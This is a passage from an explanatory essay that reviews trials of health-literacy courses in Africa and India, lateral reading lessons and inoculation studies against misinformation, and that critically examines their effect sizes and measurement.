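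The evidence that children behaved differently is weaker. Taught children were more likely than the others to say they would find out what a claim was based on (65.7% against 58.1%), but hardly more likely to say they would check whether it came from research. When asked about the last claim they had heard, 53.7% of taught children said they had thought about its basis, against 48.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. School exam results, where available, were about the same in both groups. Teachers were told to record any unexpected harm and reported none.

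### Secondary schools in three countries

The team then wrote a shorter course for teenagers, *Be Smart about Your Health*, with ten 40-minute lessons on nine concepts. Teachers used the lesson plans on a phone or computer, and students got no textbook. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) pooled three randomised trials of the course in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, with 244 schools and 11,344 students whose average age was nearly 16. One year is the longest follow-up so far.

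Across the three countries, 58.1% of taught students passed an 18-question test just after the course, against 25.7% of the control group. The pass mark was half the questions. A year later the rates were 52.6% and 28.7%, so nearly half of the taught students failed. *One‑year follow‑up effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention* reports rates of 53% and 33% for Uganda alone. Across the three countries, 27% of students missed the second test, in similar proportions in both groups.

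To measure retention, the researchers subtract the 10.76% of students who would pass by guessing from the pass rate. That leaves 47.3% just after the course and 41.8% a year later, a retention rate of 88%. They report similar retention for eight of the nine concepts, but only about 50% for the idea that treatments seldom have dramatic effects. This exception looks like an error in their table, which lists 1,270 correct students out of 4,324 as 21.3%. The paper's text gives the right figure, 29.4%, which raises retention for that concept to about 89%.

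Students who took the shorter course did somewhat worse over the year, whereas the primary-school children had improved. Chesire and colleagues suggest that the younger children got more practice from their exercise books, and that seven hours was too little time. Teachers often ran over, sometimes spending two hours on a 40-minute lesson.

The most useful part of these trials tested students on real claims. A year after the course, ten students from each school recalled a health claim they had met in the past week, said what it was based on and judged how reliable it was. Among those who identified the claim and its basis correctly, 61.6% of the taught students judged its reliability correctly, against 41.8% of the control group. Counting everyone who took part, 23% of the taught students and 12% of the control group did all three steps correctly, so most taught students still failed at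 least one step.

Students also said whether they would act on the claim and why. The researchers found no clear difference between the groups' reasons. Of the students whose answers they could code on this point, 83.5% of the taught group and 90.4% of the control group relied on personal experience, which the lessons taught students not to trust by itself. The researchers had not validated their coding scheme.

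### Toothpaste, herbs and quarrels

A programme that teaches doubt could do harm by making people reject good advice. *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions* explains that the team chose not to attack particular sources, partly because lessons that favoured health authorities over traditional healers could look like propaganda for Western medicine. The team aimed instead for "healthy skepticism towards all claims and research evidence".

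Oxman, Chesire and colleagues (2025), in *Participants' experiences of potential adverse effects of an intervention*, drew on interviews with students, teachers, parents and officials, and on lesson observations and teachers' evaluation forms. They found no sign that the course had caused harmful distrust of people or organisations. A few students, though, worried that they might refuse a medicine that would help them because they had heard only weak reasons for taking it.

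Misunderstanding was much more common. The lessons used the claim that toothpaste cures pimples as an example of an unreliable claim, and some students went home and tried the toothpaste. One student who used to put burns in cold water now believed, "after learning this lesson", that flour or egg yolk would heal them. In the one-year survey, half of the teachers said they had seen students rely on claims that the lessons had used as bad examples.

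The course also caused family quarrels. In the survey, 82.1% of taught students said they had challenged their parents or other adults at home because of the lessons. Many of the disagreements described in the interviews were about herbal remedies. One student stopped taking the herbs her mother gave her and said that her mother sometimes beat her for it. Another student's mother said her daughter took a herbal medicine off the fire and threw it away before the mother could give it to another child. So some students applied the lessons to claims their families favoured.

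Researchers did not ask these questions in the control schools, so the survey can't show how much of the stress or conflict the course caused. In the interviews, students named the lessons as the reason, which makes a causal link plausible in individual cases. According to Oxman and colleagues, most researchers who teach critical thinking about health do not look for harms, so the lack of reported harms in other studies isn't reassuring.

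### Health misinformation in Bihar

In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of course in Bihar, India's poorest state. They worked with a state government agency, Jeevika, which offered it as an official course with a certificate. They recruited 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages and randomly assigned about half of the villages to the course. Students in the other villages took spoken English lessons, so both groups spent the same amount of time on something new.

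The course had four 90-minute sessions over about 14 weeks, with homework in between. The first covered what misinformation is and the damage it does. The second covered biases, including confirmation bias, and how the media slant news. In the third, students learned to judge sources and to decide what was worth sharing. In the last, they practised talking to relatives, for example by acting out a family dinner at which a parent repeats a false claim. Nearly all the examples were about health. Students attended about three of the four sessions on average, which is fairly good for an after-school course.

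A few weeks later, interviewers read students eight statements, four of them true, and asked how accurate each was. The false ones were that cow urine cures COVID-19, that papaya leaves cure dengue, that exorcism treats snake bites and that mobile phone towers cause cancer. Two of the true ones were that smoking causes lung cancer and that handwashing prevents infections. The classes had covered only two of the eight statements.

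Taught students were 0.32 standard deviations better at telling true statements from false ones. They believed all four false statements less, with the largest drop for cow urine (0.44) and the smallest for phone towers (0.18), but they also became more doubtful of the true ones. The researchers call this a reasonable trade-off in a country where well-known news channels have passed off video-game clips as combat footage. That argument may hold for television news, but it is weaker for true statements about vaccines and handwashing. The added doubt was small, however, and taught students considered vaccines safer than the control group did.

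About four months after the course, the team telephoned a random subset of 2,059 students and a parent or guardian of each. The students' advantage on health claims was still 0.26 standard deviations, and their extra doubt about true claims was no longer statistically detectable. They also did better, by 0.31 standard deviations, on political stories that had spread during the 2024 general election, although the teachers had avoided politics. They believed false political stories less, with no drop in their belief in true ones. This is the best evidence from either programme that students had learned to tell true claims from false ones and could apply that skill to another subject.

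Parents of taught students were also better at judging health claims, by 0.27. Students had taken home summary sheets and assignments that involved the family, so parents may have read the material or talked it over. The researchers found no reliable effect on parents for the other outcomes.

Taught students could not define confirmation bias or media bias any better than the others, which fits the earlier finding from the Pittsburgh games that naming a bias and avoiding it are partly separate skills. They were also no more willing to correct a friend. Overall, they were no more interested in a newspaper subscription over an entertainment magazine, or in volunteering as a "truth ambassador" in their village. The boys did shift on these measures of action but the girls did not, which the researchers attributed to limits on what girls in Bihar can do in public.

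The misinformation teachers, who included journalists, professors and fact-checkers, came through a different recruiter from the English teachers, so some of the effect may be due to better teaching. This design flaw is hard to fix afterwards. The researchers estimate the cost at $4.84 per student, or under $1 if ordinary school teachers ran the sessions and there were no start-up costs, but they did not test whether ordinary teachers would get the same results.

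### How the two programmes compare

| | Uganda, primary | Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, secondary | Bihar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly taught | Whether a claim rests on a fair comparison | The same, with fewer concepts | Sources, biases, sharing and talking to family |
| Planned class time | 12 hours | About 7 hours | 6 hours |
| Control group | Usual lessons | Usual lessons | English course |
| Main test | Two questions on each concept taught | Two questions on each concept taught | Eight statements, six of them new |
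| Last follow-up | 1 year | 1 year | About 4 months |
| Effect then, in standard deviations | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.26 on health, 0.31 on politics |

(The two African figures come from dividing the gap in average scores by the spread of scores, so they are approximate.)

The results do not show that the African lessons worked three times as well. Those lessons had more class time, at least in primary school, but their test also asked about exactly the concepts taught, in the terms the teachers had used. Children in the control schools had probably never come across the idea of a fair comparison. Nsangi and colleagues wrote their own test because no suitable one existed. They point out that researchers who do this tend to find larger effects, and they warn against comparing their results with those of other programmes.

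The Bihar researchers also wrote their own questions, but most of their statements were new to the students, and the political ones covered a different subject from the lessons. Their use of an English course for comparison also guards against the possibility that any new, well-run class would raise scores. The smaller effect in Bihar is probably closer to what a reader could expect outside the classroom. It is about as large as the effect in the pooled bias trials, and Amar and colleagues equate it to moving a student from the 50th to the 61st percentile.

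The cause of the gains in Bihar is unclear, because the course combined several lessons with a trusted sponsor and keen teachers. Schoenberger reports in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that the next step is a trial in Brazilian public schools that will compare two ways of teaching media literacy.

### Disputes, decisions and family remedies

None of these trials asked students to judge a dispute between scientists. The Bihar statements were plainly true or false, with the possible exception of the one on phone towers, where a few credentialed researchers still disagree with the mainstream. The course changed students' minds least on that statement. The African tests mostly asked whether a claim had a good basis. In a real dispute, such as the one over hormone therapy, both sides have experts and studies, and the reader has to decide which comparison was fairer. The Ugandan children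 found judging comparisons the hardest part of their test.

Students who understand the concepts can also draw the wrong conclusion. At a funeral, one student told a brother to think before buying a drug against vomiting and, when he got angry, insisted that "the drug doesn't work, because the basis of the claim is weak". The lessons justify calling the basis weak, but that only makes it uncertain whether the drug works. Many herbal remedies in these countries have no good research either way, so students often can't find out more, and judging a claim correctly doesn't settle whether to use the treatment.

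The trials rely almost entirely on students' own accounts of their health decisions. The Bihar team wanted to know whether its students later got vaccinated, but could not get the records. Students there reported less reliance on traditional healers and home remedies for serious illness, which matters because 87% of them had believed in alternative medicine at the start. But they had just spent four months in a government course that made the desired answer fairly clear, so some may have said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear.

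Political loyalty might also limit how much students apply the lessons, since some traditional remedies in India have become a symbol of Hindu nationalism. Amar and colleagues found no sign that students from families that supported the governing party learned less. But this check was crude, because they could not ask students about politics directly and instead estimated each family's party from what local leaders said about how its caste group voted.

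The Bihar course taught some ways to find out who was right, such as searching for the origin of a picture and consulting fact-checking websites. But only 19% of the students used the internet, so most had little chance to practise these methods.

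## Teaching students to check who is behind a website

The African lessons taught pupils to ask what a claim was based on, while other lessons teach students to ask first who is making it. *Lateral reading* means leaving a page to look up its author or publisher in other sources before reading the page closely. The name refers to browser tabs, which open side by side. Ordinary, or vertical, reading means staying on the page and working down it.

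### Fact-checkers, historians and students

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) asked ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers at news organisations and 25 first-year Stanford students to think aloud while they judged live websites. Earlier research had found that historians begin with a document's author and origins, so the historians seemed likely to do well.

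In one task, participants had up to ten minutes to compare articles on bullying from two American medical groups. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has a few hundred members and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article advised schools against programmes that focus on particular groups of pupils. Its page had an official-looking logo, an abstract, a doctor's name and ten references.

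Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Five historians wavered between the two, and 15 of the 25 students preferred the College. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the organisation's name. He read the Wikipedia entry, which linked to newspaper reports, and returned to the article after 80 seconds. He then realised that the article's advice against singling out any group probably referred to gay pupils and pupils of colour, and said he would have missed this by reading the article alone.

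Most historians stayed on the page much longer. Seven commented on the article's references, generally as a reason to trust it, although four of the ten references led to an online dictionary, two Yahoo blogs and a conservative legal group. Students liked the layout and the lack of advertisements, and nine of them never left the site.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
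| Average time before leaving the College's page (those who left) | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Judging the College (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Judging the Academy (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Judging a minimum-wage website (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Finding who paid for a lawsuit (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Wineburg and McGrew asked students and fact-checkers to find out who had paid for a lawsuit challenging job protection for Californian teachers. Students were the fastest to name the businessman who had funded it, but 15 of them either never found the name or relied only on questionable sources, such as a teachers' union site. Fact-checkers took about 25 seconds longer because they read through the search results before choosing one, a habit that Wineburg and McGrew call "click restraint".

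The test somewhat favored the fact-checkers, because the scoring rewarded finding out who was behind a site, which is part of their job, and the researchers chose sites where that mattered. Each professional group had only ten people, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the difference in method was very clear. The two historians who read laterally did much better than their colleagues.

### A website about the minimum wage

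One of the test sites, minimumwage.com, carried an article arguing that food would cost more and jobs would be scarcer if the United States raised wages to Danish levels. It linked to the *New York Times* and the *Columbia Journalism Review*. Its "About" page described the site as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a nonprofit that sponsors "nonpartisan research" by university economists.

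One fact-checker looked at the article for six seconds, opened the "About" page, and followed the link to the institute. She found nothing useful in its description of itself, so after about half a minute she searched for its name. She skipped the first four results and chose an entry on SourceWatch, a website about corporate influence, which described the institute as one of several front groups created by a public relations firm. The entry quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the address and seen no sign of an institute. To confirm this, she followed the citation to a public radio story and searched its text for the institute's name. After a little over two minutes, she had established that the site belonged to Berman and Company, which lobbies for restaurants and hotels. Neither the website nor the institute's pages mentioned the firm.

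All ten fact-checkers traced the site to the firm or its owner. Only six of the ten historians and 40% of the students did, even after being prompted to find out who was paying. One historian tried to read laterally, but she searched for the site's name with a stray space and without adding words such as "funding". Every result came from the organisation she was investigating, so she gave up and went back to reading its research.

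The fact-checkers' findings are a reason to distrust the site's choice of evidence, but not to believe the opposite of what the article said, since economists with no ties to restaurants also disagree about how minimum wages affect jobs. A reader who wants to know about jobs still has to find better evidence elsewhere.

The method also depends on knowing which other sources to trust. SourceWatch belongs to a campaigning group, the Center for Media and Democracy, and the fact-checker relied on it only after confirming the point elsewhere. Someone who thinks the *New York Times* and public radio are as partisan as the lobbyists could follow the same steps and not believe anything they found.

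### Checklists

Schools and libraries have usually taught students to use a checklist instead, with questions to ask about a page, as many as 30 in some versions. The best-known checklist is the CRAAP test, which stands for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Many college library websites recommend it or a similar list.

The minimum-wage page would do well on such a test if the reader stayed on the site. It was relevant and cited well-known newspapers, and the organisation behind it appeared to be a charity with a research programme and no political purpose. The institute's web address ended in ".org", which some guides treat as a good sign, but Andrews (2022) points out in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* that anyone who pays the fee can register one. Wineburg and McGrew argue that checklists can make students easier to fool by directing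 their attention to the features that are easiest to fake. *Cut the CRAAP* (2024), a chapter on teaching source evaluation, recommends replacing the test with lateral reading.

This criticism applies more to how students use checklists than to the questions themselves. "What is the purpose of this page?" is a good question, and a student could answer it by searching for the publisher. The problem arises when students take the answer from the page itself, because they have to look elsewhere to find any interest it doesn't disclose.

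### The trial in Nebraska

Wineburg's team then tested whether teachers could pass on the fact-checkers' habits. A trial lesson series with 441 students at a West Coast school suggested that it was better to teach fewer strategies more thoroughly, so the team gave more time to lateral reading. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2022) reports the main study, which took place in spring 2019 in the required high-school government classes of the Lincoln, Nebraska, school district. The study compared 271 students whose teachers gave them six lessons of about an hour each with 228 students in ordinary government classes.

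The plan for the third lesson contrasts the two ways of reading. The teacher first shows what a reader might conclude about againstmalaria.com from the page alone, which has a plain design, a ".com" address and prominent requests for money. Students then search in groups and find that the Against Malaria Foundation is a well-regarded charity. Next they look at a tweet by Joseph Mercola, a doctor with more than 280,000 followers, and discover that he sells disputed supplements and has received several warnings from the US drug regulator. Using both examples is a sensible precaution against blanket suspicion, because students learn that a source can turn out to be better than it looks as well as worse.

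Students took a six-task test before and after the lessons, with the same questions but different online material. In one task, they judged a climate change website sponsored by fossil fuel companies. In another, they chose the better source between a well-referenced Wikipedia entry and a page on a university's web address. The university page was a student's essay in one version of the test and gun-lobby material posted on a personal page in the other.

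Students who had the lessons roughly doubled their scores and improved significantly more than the comparison group. Andrews reports that they earned only half of the possible points, so they had started with about a quarter. This is a good result for six hours of teaching, but most students were still far from reading like fact-checkers.

The test may also favour suspicious students. In four of the six tasks, the right answer was to doubt the material, and in the other two, students chose the better of two sources. No task had them judge a single trustworthy site that looked unpromising, as the malaria charity's did. The same organisation wrote the lessons and designed the test, and Google's charitable arm paid for the study. Google has an interest in lessons that send students to a search engine, though the lessons also warn that search rankings can mislead.

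### Later studies

Other classes have shown similar changes in behaviour. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2023) studied 2,278 Canadian middle and high school students who took the CTRL-F course. Before the course, students said they preferred some lateral reading strategies but rarely used them. Canadian Teacher Magazine's *The Case for a Lateral Reading Approach to Online Source Evaluation* reports that students left the page to do research 11% of the time before the course and 59% after. Digital Inquiry Group's *Middle School Students Are Smarter Online Readers* reports that younger students searched more after their lessons but also kept their old habits.

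Students who leave a website to check who is behind it can still misjudge it. *Measuring what matters* analysed answers from the students of an American biology teacher who had helped to design the lessons. The students had to judge Friends of Science, a website that denies human responsibility for climate change and takes money from the fossil fuel industry. Before the lessons, 8 of 109 answers showed an attempt to read laterally, and afterwards 67 did. But some of these students still found the site credible because engineers worked for it or because large companies such as ExxonMobil funded it. The study had no comparison group, since its purpose was to examine the test questions.

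*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) gives the best overall estimate. It pooled 64 controlled studies, with 17,120 participants, of four ways of teaching people to judge sources, and found an average effect of 0.42 standard deviations. For the 14 studies of lateral reading, the average effect was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.75), so the average trained person would do better than about 71% of untrained people. That is about twice the pooled effect of lessons on cognitive bias.

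The gains may be smaller in practice. Lateral reading's advantage over the other methods combined was significant only at the lenient 10% level that Fendt and colleagues had chosen. Its results also varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a moderate loss (−0.34) to a very large gain (1.44). Across all four methods, training improved how people searched (0.51) and what they knew about sources (0.52) more than how well they judged credibility (0.29), which is the skill readers need most.

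One of Fendt and colleagues' own checks suggests that many disappointing results were never published, although they thought it unlikely that unpublished failures had distorted their results. About 51% of the published results were statistically significant, but the check estimated that only 16% of all the results researchers had obtained, published or not, would be (range 6% to 32%). Another check lowered the overall effect from 0.42 to 0.36.

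A large trial in Germany gave a more modest result. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) tested a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults. Some learned to look up news outlets, and others learned to search for evidence about particular claims. Both lessons slightly improved people's ability to tell good information from bad, but some of the gains could have been due to chance. Two weeks later, everyone had improved, possibly because they had practised on the test. A short lesson is a weaker treatment than six hours with a trained teacher, but it is the kind most adults might realistically get.

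### When searching makes things worse

All these lessons assume that searching helps. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, found that searching can make people more likely to believe false stories. According to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*, they asked 3,006 people to judge recent news stories and encouraged some of them to search online first. The searchers were 19% more likely to rate a false story as true, and four further experiments gave consistent results. The 19% is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 people believed a false story without searching, about 36 in 100 would believe it after searching.

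The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality information. If a false story appeared yesterday, reliable outlets may not have covered it yet, while several unreliable ones have copied it. Someone who searches for words from the headline then gets a page of those copies and concludes that several sources agree. The historian whose search returned only the lobbyists' own pages had much the same problem. People who got poor results may have differed in other ways, such as how they worded their searches, so the results may not fully explain the effect.

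Searching also increased belief in true stories from low-quality outlets, according to the study's abstract, while the evidence on true stories from mainstream outlets was inconsistent. This suggests that searching made people more willing to believe a story whether or not it was true, rather than suspicious of everything.

Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, contrasted the finding with the usual advice to open new tabs. The two conflict only partly. Aslett's participants were encouraged to search but not taught how, whereas the Nebraska students learned to examine the results before clicking. Fact-checkers also usually search for the publisher, and an outlet that has existed for years tends to have left some record, even when nobody has yet examined a story it published yesterday. The German trial tested both kinds of search, and neither had much effect. Aslett and colleagues recommend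 that media literacy courses teach only strategies that researchers have tested.

Good sources alone may not correct a false belief either. Derksen, Michaud-Leclerc and Nordstrom (2026) describe a randomised trial that gave secondary-school students in Malawi access to Wikipedia. The students used it heavily, and the researchers nudged them to look up the right information. Nearly all of them still had serious misconceptions about pregnancy and HIV risk, which lasted for years after they gained access to the full internet. This seems to be partly because they were so confident in their wrong answers that they saw little reason to check them.

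### Choosing between experts

A non-expert who can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, or whether they support the conclusion, may have a better chance of judging the expert. The philosophical case for judging a claim by its source starts from this point. The practice can still look like a fallacy, because logic textbooks warn against attacking the speaker instead of the argument, and a lobbyist's argument may be sound.

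In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice could use when two experts disagree: the arguments on each side, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of each expert's competence (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their past records.

Goldman thought that arguments could help even a novice who doesn't understand them. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps ignoring them, that is some evidence in favour of the first, though it may show only that the first is the better debater. Experts' past records are more useful when the subject produces results that anyone can check. For example, a novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day, but many medical disputes don't produce results that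 are so easy to check.

His most useful point is that another expert's endorsement adds evidence only if that expert has some ability to notice when the first one is wrong. The experts don't have to be completely independent. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. One endorsement doubles the odds that the claim is true, and five independent ones multiply the odds by 32. But if four of the five would repeat whatever the first one said, all five together only double the odds. A novice who counted the articles repeating the beta-amyloid claim would have been far too confident, since most of the supporting evidence came from one laboratory.

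Elizabeth Anderson, also a philosopher, turned this kind of thinking into criteria for the public in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She argued that an ordinary person with internet access can judge a scientist's expertise, honesty, and what she calls epistemic responsibility. Expertise runs from no training, through a doctorate in another field, to active research and recognised leadership in the field itself. A person can check honesty by looking for conflicts of interest, past misconduct, or quotations taken out of context. Epistemic responsibility is roughly a willingness to answer to evidence and to other experts. Scientists fail on this if they avoid peer review or keep repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation.

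Anderson then asks whether the people who pass these tests agree. Her main example is global warming, where a reader can find surveys of the research and reports by scientific academies without understanding a climate model. The experts clearly agree, and she blames the public's failure to accept this on factors such as misleading news coverage and people's tendency to listen mainly to those who share their values.

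Lateral reading is a quick way to gather some of this evidence. It is good for finding out a source's interests and reputation, and it can show whether an impressive-sounding body represents a profession or a few hundred dissenters. It would have worked well on the 2017 article about wireless radiation, which relied heavily on a report led by one of the article's own authors.

### When qualified experts disagree

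These tests may stop helping when qualified people disagree, as they do over hormone therapy. Anderson's criteria could rule out a few of the speakers, but the rest would still disagree. Through lateral reading, students would learn more about everyone involved, but not whose evidence was better.

A defender can reply that it is useful to know when experts are split. If well-qualified experts disagree, it is usually reasonable to be unsure, and a reader who learns of the disagreement avoids trusting whichever side they heard first. Goldman's approach allows for this, since a novice can lean slightly towards one side without being certain. This is sound advice for someone who only needs an opinion, but a patient who must decide this month whether to take a drug needs more.

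The PACE trial is a harder case because the tests would have given a misleading answer. Anderson's ranking of expertise would have favoured the investigators over the patients who disputed the recovery rate. Her test of whether scientists answer their critics might eventually have counted against the investigators, but they did publish replies, and a reader would have needed to follow the exchange closely to apply the test.

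Comparing the PACE paper with the trial's protocol exposed the problem. That also requires leaving the page, as does following a citation to its source, but the purpose is to check the evidence instead of the publisher. Fendt and colleagues mention recent evidence that lateral reading lessons work better when they also teach some assessment of content. The Nebraska lessons focused on who was behind a page, which suits the many websites that hide their backers, but the PACE investigators had put their names and universities on the paper.

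## Short lessons on manipulation techniques

Lateral reading helps readers find out who is behind a claim, but it is less useful when a respected scientist or newspaper makes a bad argument. Researchers use *inoculation* to prepare readers for such arguments by showing them a weakened example of a misleading technique, so that they will resist it later. The method is also called prebunking because the correction comes before the falsehood. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines.

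### A warning, an example and a refutation

An inoculation starts with a warning that someone may try to mislead you. It then gives a weakened example of the trick, often from an unrelated or harmless subject, and explains what is wrong with it. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) used an old cigarette advertisement in which 20,679 physicians said that Lucky Strikes were "less irritating". It explained that the tobacco industry had used people who seemed to be experts but had no relevant expertise, and that others had done something similar with climate change. Someone who has read this has an answer ready when a website presents a long list of scientists who reject global warming.

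Earlier researchers mostly inoculated people against a single argument. Teaching people to recognize a manipulation technique could protect them against many arguments, including ones that nobody has made yet. McGill OSS's *The Anatomy of a Bad Argument* describes five techniques of science denial. Mark Hoofnagle proposed them in 2007, and John Cook, the lead researcher on the cigarette lesson, later turned them into the acronym FLICC.

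| Technique | Example |
|---|---|
| Fake experts | A dentist speaks as an authority on vaccines |
| Logical fallacies | Hitler opposed smoking, so people who want smoking bans are Nazis |
| Impossible expectations | Nobody should accept global warming without precise temperature data from 10,000 years ago |
| Cherry picking | Someone cites one retracted paper linking vaccines to autism and ignores all the others |
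| Conspiracy theories | Peer review is a form of censorship, and drug companies invented the COVID-19 data |

These labels work best when the reader already knows which side has the evidence. A reader has to know about the studies left out to recognize cherry-picking, and what real expertise in the subject looks like to recognize a fake expert. In the hormone dispute, the WHI investigators want large trials of newer products before doctors assume those products are safer. An opponent could call that an impossible expectation, but it is also a normal scientific standard.

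### Two experiments on climate claims

Cook and colleagues tested two lessons on Americans. In the first experiment, 714 people estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Surveys of the scientists and their papers put the figure at around 97%. Four of the five groups first read an invented news article that gave dissenting scientists as much space as mainstream ones. Before the article, some people read a lesson on how the tobacco industry had staged a false debate about smoking, some read about the 97% figure, and some read both.

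| Group | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|
| No article | 68.9% |
| Article only | 63.5% |
| Lesson, then article | 70.0% |
| 97% figure, then article | 86.1% |
| Both, then article | 83.9% |

The lesson cancelled the effect of the article. The 97% figure had a much larger effect, which is hardly surprising because the question asked for a number people had just read. The lesson also lowered trust in the dissenting scientists without changing trust in climate scientists, so the distrust it created seems fairly well targeted.

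The second experiment, with 392 people, used a real piece of misinformation, the Oregon Petition. The petition rejects human-caused global warming and has more than 31,000 signatures from people with science degrees. But a bachelor's degree was enough to sign, and over 99% of the signatories have no expertise in climate science. Before reading about the petition, one group read the lesson on the cigarette advertisement, which did not mention the petition.

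The average estimate of agreement was 54.5% among people who read nothing, 44.5% among those who read only about the petition, and 51.6% among those who had the lesson first. These differences were not statistically significant. The clearer result was that the petition mainly influenced strong supporters of free markets, and the lesson removed this effect. But that result depends on a three-way interaction in groups of fewer than 100 people, and interactions replicated less often in the forecasting research.

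A fourth group read the lesson without the petition. Their average estimate was 50.4%, about four points below that of people who had read nothing, but chance could easily explain the gap. Such an effect is still worth looking for, because agreement among thousands of real climate scientists is also an argument from numbers, and a lesson about 20,679 misguided physicians might make people doubt that argument too.

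### Ninety-second videos

In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short animated videos with Jigsaw, a Google unit where one of them works. Each video covers one technique: emotionally manipulative language, incoherence (arguments that contradict each other), false dichotomies, scapegoating, or *ad hominem* attacks (on a person instead of an argument). The examples are humorous and avoid politics, and one comes from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

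In five experiments with 5,416 Americans, people watched either one of these videos or a video about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post had two versions, one that used the technique and a neutral one on the same subject, and each person saw one of them at random. The table shows how much better the trained group was at telling the two kinds of post apart, in standard deviations.

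| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Choosing what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10* |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10* | 0.11* |
| *Ad hominem* attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

(* Not statistically significant.)

These are good results for a 90-second video, and the emotional-language video did at least as well in a repeat experiment a year later. People improved much more at recognising the technique than at judging whether a post was trustworthy. Similarly, the bias training had smaller effects on tests that were less like the lesson.

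The team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, which showed them to about 5.4 million people. About 967,000 of them watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some of these viewers saw one question asking which technique a headline used. One headline presented a false dichotomy, that caffeine either works for four hours or does nothing. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen a video.

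Viewers did slightly better. The effect size was 0.09 on a scale for comparing percentages (Cohen's h), just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth having. A difference of that size is at most four or five extra correct answers per hundred people. The advertisements cost about five cents per view, so even a small benefit might be worth the money. The larger problem is that every headline in the test used one of the techniques, so someone who saw emotional language everywhere after watching a video about it would have scored very well.

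### Why catching more falsehoods is not enough

In an invented example, a reader flags items that seem misleading. Before a lesson, the reader flags 80% of misleading items and 20% of sound ones, and afterwards 90% of misleading items and 34% of sound ones. An experimenter who tested only misleading items would report a clear improvement and miss the increase in sound items flagged by mistake.

*Signal detection theory* provides separate measures of a reader's ability to distinguish misleading items from sound ones and their willingness to flag items. It assumes that each item raises some level of suspicion, and that these levels form one bell curve for sound items and another, higher on the scale, for misleading ones. The reader flags every item above some threshold. The discernment score, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations.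 Lowering the threshold makes the reader flag more items of both kinds but does not change d′.

To calculate d′, you convert each percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, called z. A share of 50% has a z of 0, and 84% has a z of about 1. Then you subtract the z for sound items from the z for misleading ones. The threshold is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed, so a lower number means the reader flags more readily.

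| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading items flagged | 80% (z = 0.84) | 90% (z = 1.28) |
| Sound items flagged | 20% (z = −0.84) | 34% (z = −0.41) |
| Discernment (d′) | 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 | 1.28 − (−0.41) = 1.69 |
| Threshold | 0 | −0.43 |

The reader's discernment score is still about 1.7, and only the threshold has moved. If most items are sound, the lesson has made the reader less accurate overall. With 700 sound items and 300 misleading ones, the reader judges 800 correctly before the lesson and 732 after it. A flag from the reader is also weaker evidence that an item is misleading, because flags were four times as common on misleading items as on sound ones before the lesson and are only about 2.6 times as common after it.

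Even when researchers test both kinds of item, subtracting one score from the other can make a shift in threshold look like learning. Suppose a more trusting reader flags 52% of misleading items and 5% of sound ones, a gap of 47 points. If a lesson moved this reader to 80% and 20%, the gap would grow to 60 points, but d′ would be about 1.7 both times. In the video experiments, researchers measured discernment by subtracting average ratings, so some of the gains could in principle have come from a shift in threshold.

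### The reanalysis of the games

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) applied this kind of analysis to five earlier papers on two online games. In *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, the player acts as a producer of fake news and gains followers by using six techniques, such as impersonating people and spreading conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute version about COVID-19. In the original experiments, people rated true and false news items before and after playing. Most of the papers concluded that the games helped people spot misinformation.

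Between the two tests, players' ability to tell true items from false ones improved by 0.17 standard deviations. But people who had played Tetris or no game also improved, by 0.09, and the difference of 0.08 could easily be due to chance. Players' general suspicion rose by 0.57, compared with 0.16 in the control groups, a statistically significant difference of 0.41.

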